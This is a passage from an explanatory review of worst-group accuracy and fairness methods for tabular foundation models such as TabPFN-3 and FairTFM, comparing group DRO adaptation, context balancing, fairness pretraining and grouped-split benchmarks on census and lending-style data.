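Once adapted, the model needs no group label or cluster for a new applicant. Adaptation took 24 seconds per result on average, compared with 214 for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

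The method raised worst-group accuracy on the five datasets from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean group accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. The largest gain in worst-group accuracy was on bank marketing, from 43.0% to 80.1%. The method also raised the average worst-group accuracy of four other foundation models by 15 to 22 points. In the simulation, the median share of minority cases' attention that went to their own group rose from 0.23 to 0.56.

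### What the gain depends on

Kim and colleagues repeated the adaptation with different sets of parameters, each time using either the ordinary average loss or group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the five datasets.

| Parameters trained | Share of model | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query scaling | 0.016% | 47.3% | 72.6% |
| Whole decoder | 0.8% | 48.7% | 71.9% |
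| Everything except the decoder | 99.2% | 48.4% | 68.9% |
| Whole model | About 100% | 48.0% | 69.0% |
| Added input layer | About 0.1% | 45.5% | 66.6% |

Switching from the average loss to group DRO added at least 20 points in every row, while the choice of which parameters to train made a difference of at most 6. The main advantage of training only the query scaling is that it takes little compute. Some of the gain from group DRO could come from how the final model was chosen, since only the group DRO runs stopped according to the worst estimated group.

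The clusters used in training do not seem essential. Another version of the method draws random subsets of the context, computes TabPFN-3's predictions from each subset, and trains against the least favorable mixture of those predictions and small changes to the embeddings. With random subsets it reached 69.3%, the same as with clustered subsets. Both still used clusters within each outcome to decide when to stop training.

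The number of clusters in the group DRO version mattered much more on the five datasets than on ACS Income.

| Clusters per outcome | Five datasets, worst-group accuracy | ACS Income within states, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| 6 | 63.9% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 61.4% | 72.6% |

Even at its worst, this is steadier than GEORGE, which lost almost 20 points on the five datasets when the number of clusters rose from two to four. Keeping the pretrained embeddings fixed probably helps, because a few noisy rows in a small cluster can then change only a small part of the model.

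### The failure in Massachusetts

On the ACS Income data, adaptation improved the worst group's results in Arizona and Michigan but worsened them in Massachusetts. For the "True groups" results in the table, Kim and colleagues ran the same adaptation with recorded group labels instead of clusters.

| Training and test state | TabPFN-3 | Adapted with clusters | Adapted with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
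| Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% | 76.4% |
| Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% | 76.1% |
| Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% | 79.3% |
| Trained in Arizona, tested in Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 78.0% |
| Trained in Massachusetts, tested in Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 76.4% |

Both failures occurred with Massachusetts training data. A model trained in Arizona and tested in Massachusetts improved, so Massachusetts residents are not especially hard to predict. The other four foundation models failed in the same two cases, losing between 1 and 13 points.

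Adaptation with true groups raised worst-group accuracy in both settings, which supports Kim and colleagues' suspicion that the clusters did not match the evaluation groups. There was also less to gain within Massachusetts, where even true groups added only 2.3 points. High incomes are probably more common there, so a model with the usual 50% threshold misses fewer high earners before adaptation.

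The method also uses the clusters to choose which version of the model to keep, so a lender would need a validation sample with recorded groups to notice such a failure.

### Simpler ways to get the same gain

A gain of 25 points is large, but other methods reached about the same level on the five datasets when they had true group labels.

| Method | True group labels | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst | ACS Income within states, worst |
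|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | No | 73.8% | 47.9% | 66.8% |
| TabPFN-3, class-balanced fine-tuning | No | 73.7% | 48.4% | 67.6% |
| TabPFN-3, adapted with clusters | No | 79.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| TabPFN-3, adapted with true groups | Yes | 79.3% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Group-balanced context | Yes | 80.1% | 72.0% | 76.1% |
| Group DRO on a plain network | Yes | 76.5% | 71.8% | 78.0% |

Group-balanced context requires no training. It gives a foundation model only labeled rows chosen so that every group is equally common. Kim and colleagues call the method Fair-TabICL, so they presumably ran it on TabICL, whose own worst-group accuracy was 47.5%. Group DRO did equally well with an ordinary network trained from scratch. Differences of a point or two among these methods are within the noise of test sets this small. Even without group labels, adaptation with clusters came close to the methods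 that had them, though it was 5 to 7 points behind on ACS Income.

As with GEORGE, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding hidden groups. All the successful methods in the table make rare outcomes count for more, and lowering the decision threshold would do this too.

Class-balanced fine-tuning hardly changed worst-group accuracy, but that doesn't rule this explanation out. The fine-tuning gives both outcomes equal total weight in the loss, which should also have raised mean group accuracy, because that measure gives equal weight to accuracy on each outcome. Mean group accuracy didn't change either. The fine-tuning probably barely altered the decisions, perhaps because its settings include a very small learning rate and early stopping, so it is a weak test of whether balancing outcomes is enough.

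Kim and colleagues do not report results for simply changing the decision threshold, although Prior Labs offers threshold tuning as an optional step after prediction. They also do not report ordinary accuracy, which may well have fallen after adaptation. In the online shopping data, about 15% of sessions end in a purchase. TabPFN-3's mean group accuracy of 79.6% would fit a model that correctly identifies 62% of purchases and 97% of other sessions, for an ordinary accuracy of about 92%. After adaptation, mean group accuracy was 85.8% and worst-group accuracy was 81.7%. If accuracy on both outcomes was at least 81.7%, ordinary accuracy would be between about 83% and 89%, compared with about 85% for always predicting "no purchase".

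The simulation is better evidence that adaptation can do more than move a threshold. Its two outcomes were equally common, and the two minority groups had different outcomes, so lowering the threshold would help one group and hurt the other. But the simulation was an easy case for clustering, because one of the two features almost revealed the attribute. To test this on real tables, researchers could tune a single threshold for unadapted TabPFN-3 on validation data and report its worst-group and ordinary accuracy alongside the adapted model's.

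### Why trees trail group DRO here

In this comparison, XGBoost's worst-group accuracy was about 25 points lower than group DRO's, whereas in the 2022 study by Gardner and colleagues, tree ensembles matched or beat group DRO. The two studies share two datasets, Adult and ACS Income.

| Dataset | Groups defined by | Tree ensemble | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Attributes only | 83.7% | 80.7% |
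| Adult | An attribute and the outcome | 52.6% | 73.9% |
| ACS Income | Attributes only | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| ACS Income | An attribute and the outcome | 66.1% | 78.0% |

The tree ensemble is LightGBM in the rows for attributes only and XGBoost in the others. The studies also used different attributes, and Gardner and colleagues used many more ACS Income records, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But the reversal is to be expected, because the same predictions can rank in opposite orders under the two definitions.

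Suppose a group contains 1,000 people, of whom 200 have high incomes. A tree ensemble identifies 104 of the 200 (52%) and is right about 752 of the other 800 (94%). Group DRO identifies 152 (76%) and is right about 640 of the others (80%). Over the whole group, the tree ensemble is 85.6% accurate and group DRO is 79.2% accurate. If the high earners and the others are scored as separate groups, the lowest accuracy is 52% for the tree ensemble and 76% for group DRO.

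The training also differed. In 2022, group DRO was trained on attribute groups, which did not particularly push it to favor the rarer outcome. Kim and colleagues trained it on groups that included the outcome, then scored it on the same kind of group. They trained XGBoost without this group information, chose its settings by overall log loss, and apparently left its decision threshold at the usual 50%.

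Neither result shows whether trees or networks are better for the worst group. A well-tuned tree ensemble remains a strong baseline when groups are defined by attributes alone, but at the standard threshold it is a poor one when groups are defined by both attribute and label. A fairer comparison with group DRO would use XGBoost with balanced row weights or tuned thresholds.

### Choosing context rows for parity

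Current tabular foundation models can't give some training rows more weight than others, so a developer who wants to rebalance the data has to choose which rows go into the context. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested three ways to prepare the context for TabPFN-2, TabICL and TabDPT on eight datasets:

- Correlation removal changes each feature to reduce its linear relation to the sensitive attribute.
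- Group balancing samples equal numbers of rows from each value of the attribute, whatever the outcome.
- Uncertainty-based selection keeps only the rows for which the attribute is hard to predict from the other features.

For the last method, they train a classifier to predict the attribute, such as sex, and use conformal prediction to list the plausible values for each row. A row stays in the context only if more than one value is plausible. This is meant to give the foundation model fewer clues about sex, so that its predictions depend less on it.

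Uncertainty-based selection most consistently reduced differences between groups on three parity measures, with little loss of overall accuracy. A basic weakness of correlation removal is that a flexible model can still use nonlinear clues to the group attribute.

The ranking changes completely when the methods are judged by worst-group accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, uncertainty-based selection scored 40.7% on the five datasets, about 7 points below TabICL with its usual context. On Adult, it scored 21.4%, while TabICL with its usual context scored 51.2%, possibly because the rows it keeps include few high earners, so the model rarely predicts a high income for anyone. That would reduce the differences between groups on parity measures, but the model would miss most high earners in every group.

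Group balancing performed far better than the other context methods in Kim and colleagues' tests, but their version may differ from the one in the original study. Balancing only the numbers of men and women would leave high incomes just as rare within each sex, so the rise from about 48% to 72% suggests that they balanced high and low incomes as well.

### Pretraining for parity

Another approach is to build fairness into pretraining. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model called FairTFM on 300,000 synthetic tables. For each table, they picked a random feature as the sensitive attribute, removed it from the other features, and divided it into categories if it was continuous.

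FairTFM has one output that predicts the outcome and another that predicts the sensitive attribute. During training, the second output learns to predict the attribute, while a gradient reversal layer before it pushes the rest of the model to make that prediction harder. A setting λ controls how strongly this affects training. A bank could then mark sex as the sensitive attribute in its labeled rows and get predictions that depend less on sex, without retraining the model or knowing a new client's sex.

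The model was tested on 120 census tasks, one for each combination of five outcomes, three sensitive attributes and eight US states. Each gap in the table is the difference between two groups in percentage points, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 74.4% | 11.6 | 9.7 |
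| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 2.5 |

FairTFM's gaps are clearly smaller, but its accuracy is 4 to 8 points below TabPFN-2.5's. At λ = 0.7, much of that loss probably comes from the model's small size rather than the fairness objective. In a check on ten tasks, an otherwise identical model without the fairness components had almost the same accuracy and larger gaps. At λ = 25, FairTFM was substantially less accurate than even that model.

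These results don't show whether the worst-served group is better off, because Kenfack and colleagues report the recall gaps but not each group's recall. A gap of 2.5 points could mean recalls of 70% and 67.5%, or of 40% and 37.5%. Hiding the attribute can also make predictions less accurate when the relation between features and outcome differs between groups. In the earlier example of applicants with identical records but default rates of 10% and 40%, a model that can't distinguish the groups has to give all these applicants the same prediction. FairTFM is a promising way to reduce disparity, but its effect on worst-group accuracy has not been measured.

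### Groups missing from the context

A foundation model can read only the labeled rows it receives, and these may include none from some groups. *Beyond IID* (2026) tests performance on such groups as part of a benchmark of 142 datasets. Its grouped splits put all rows from one source, such as a hospital, a country or a customer, in either the training data or the test data.

The benchmark compares three foundation models, used without fine-tuning, with eight conventional models. The foundation models were strongest on tables with up to 10,000 training rows and on ordinary random splits. Tuned tree ensembles and neural networks did better on grouped splits. The benchmark also uses a regression to separate the effect of grouping from that of size. The regression predicts the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset, with TabPFN-3 added to the candidates. The only significant predictors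 were having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split.

Part of the deficit on grouped data may come from how the researchers prepared the tables. They removed or replaced the column that identifies the source, which helped most models on average, but TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better on the unchanged data. The conventional models also benefited from tuning and from combining several fitted models, while the foundation models ran with their default settings.

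Grouped splits and worst-group accuracy test different things. A grouped split measures how well a model predicts for sources absent from its training data. *Beyond IID* scores these predictions over the whole test set, using AUC for binary outcomes, so a model could do well on new hospitals overall and still fail older women in all of them. Kim and colleagues instead measured performance when every group is present in training but some are rare. A lender expanding into a new region faces both problems, so it would need to hold out whole regions and calculate accuracy for each group within them.
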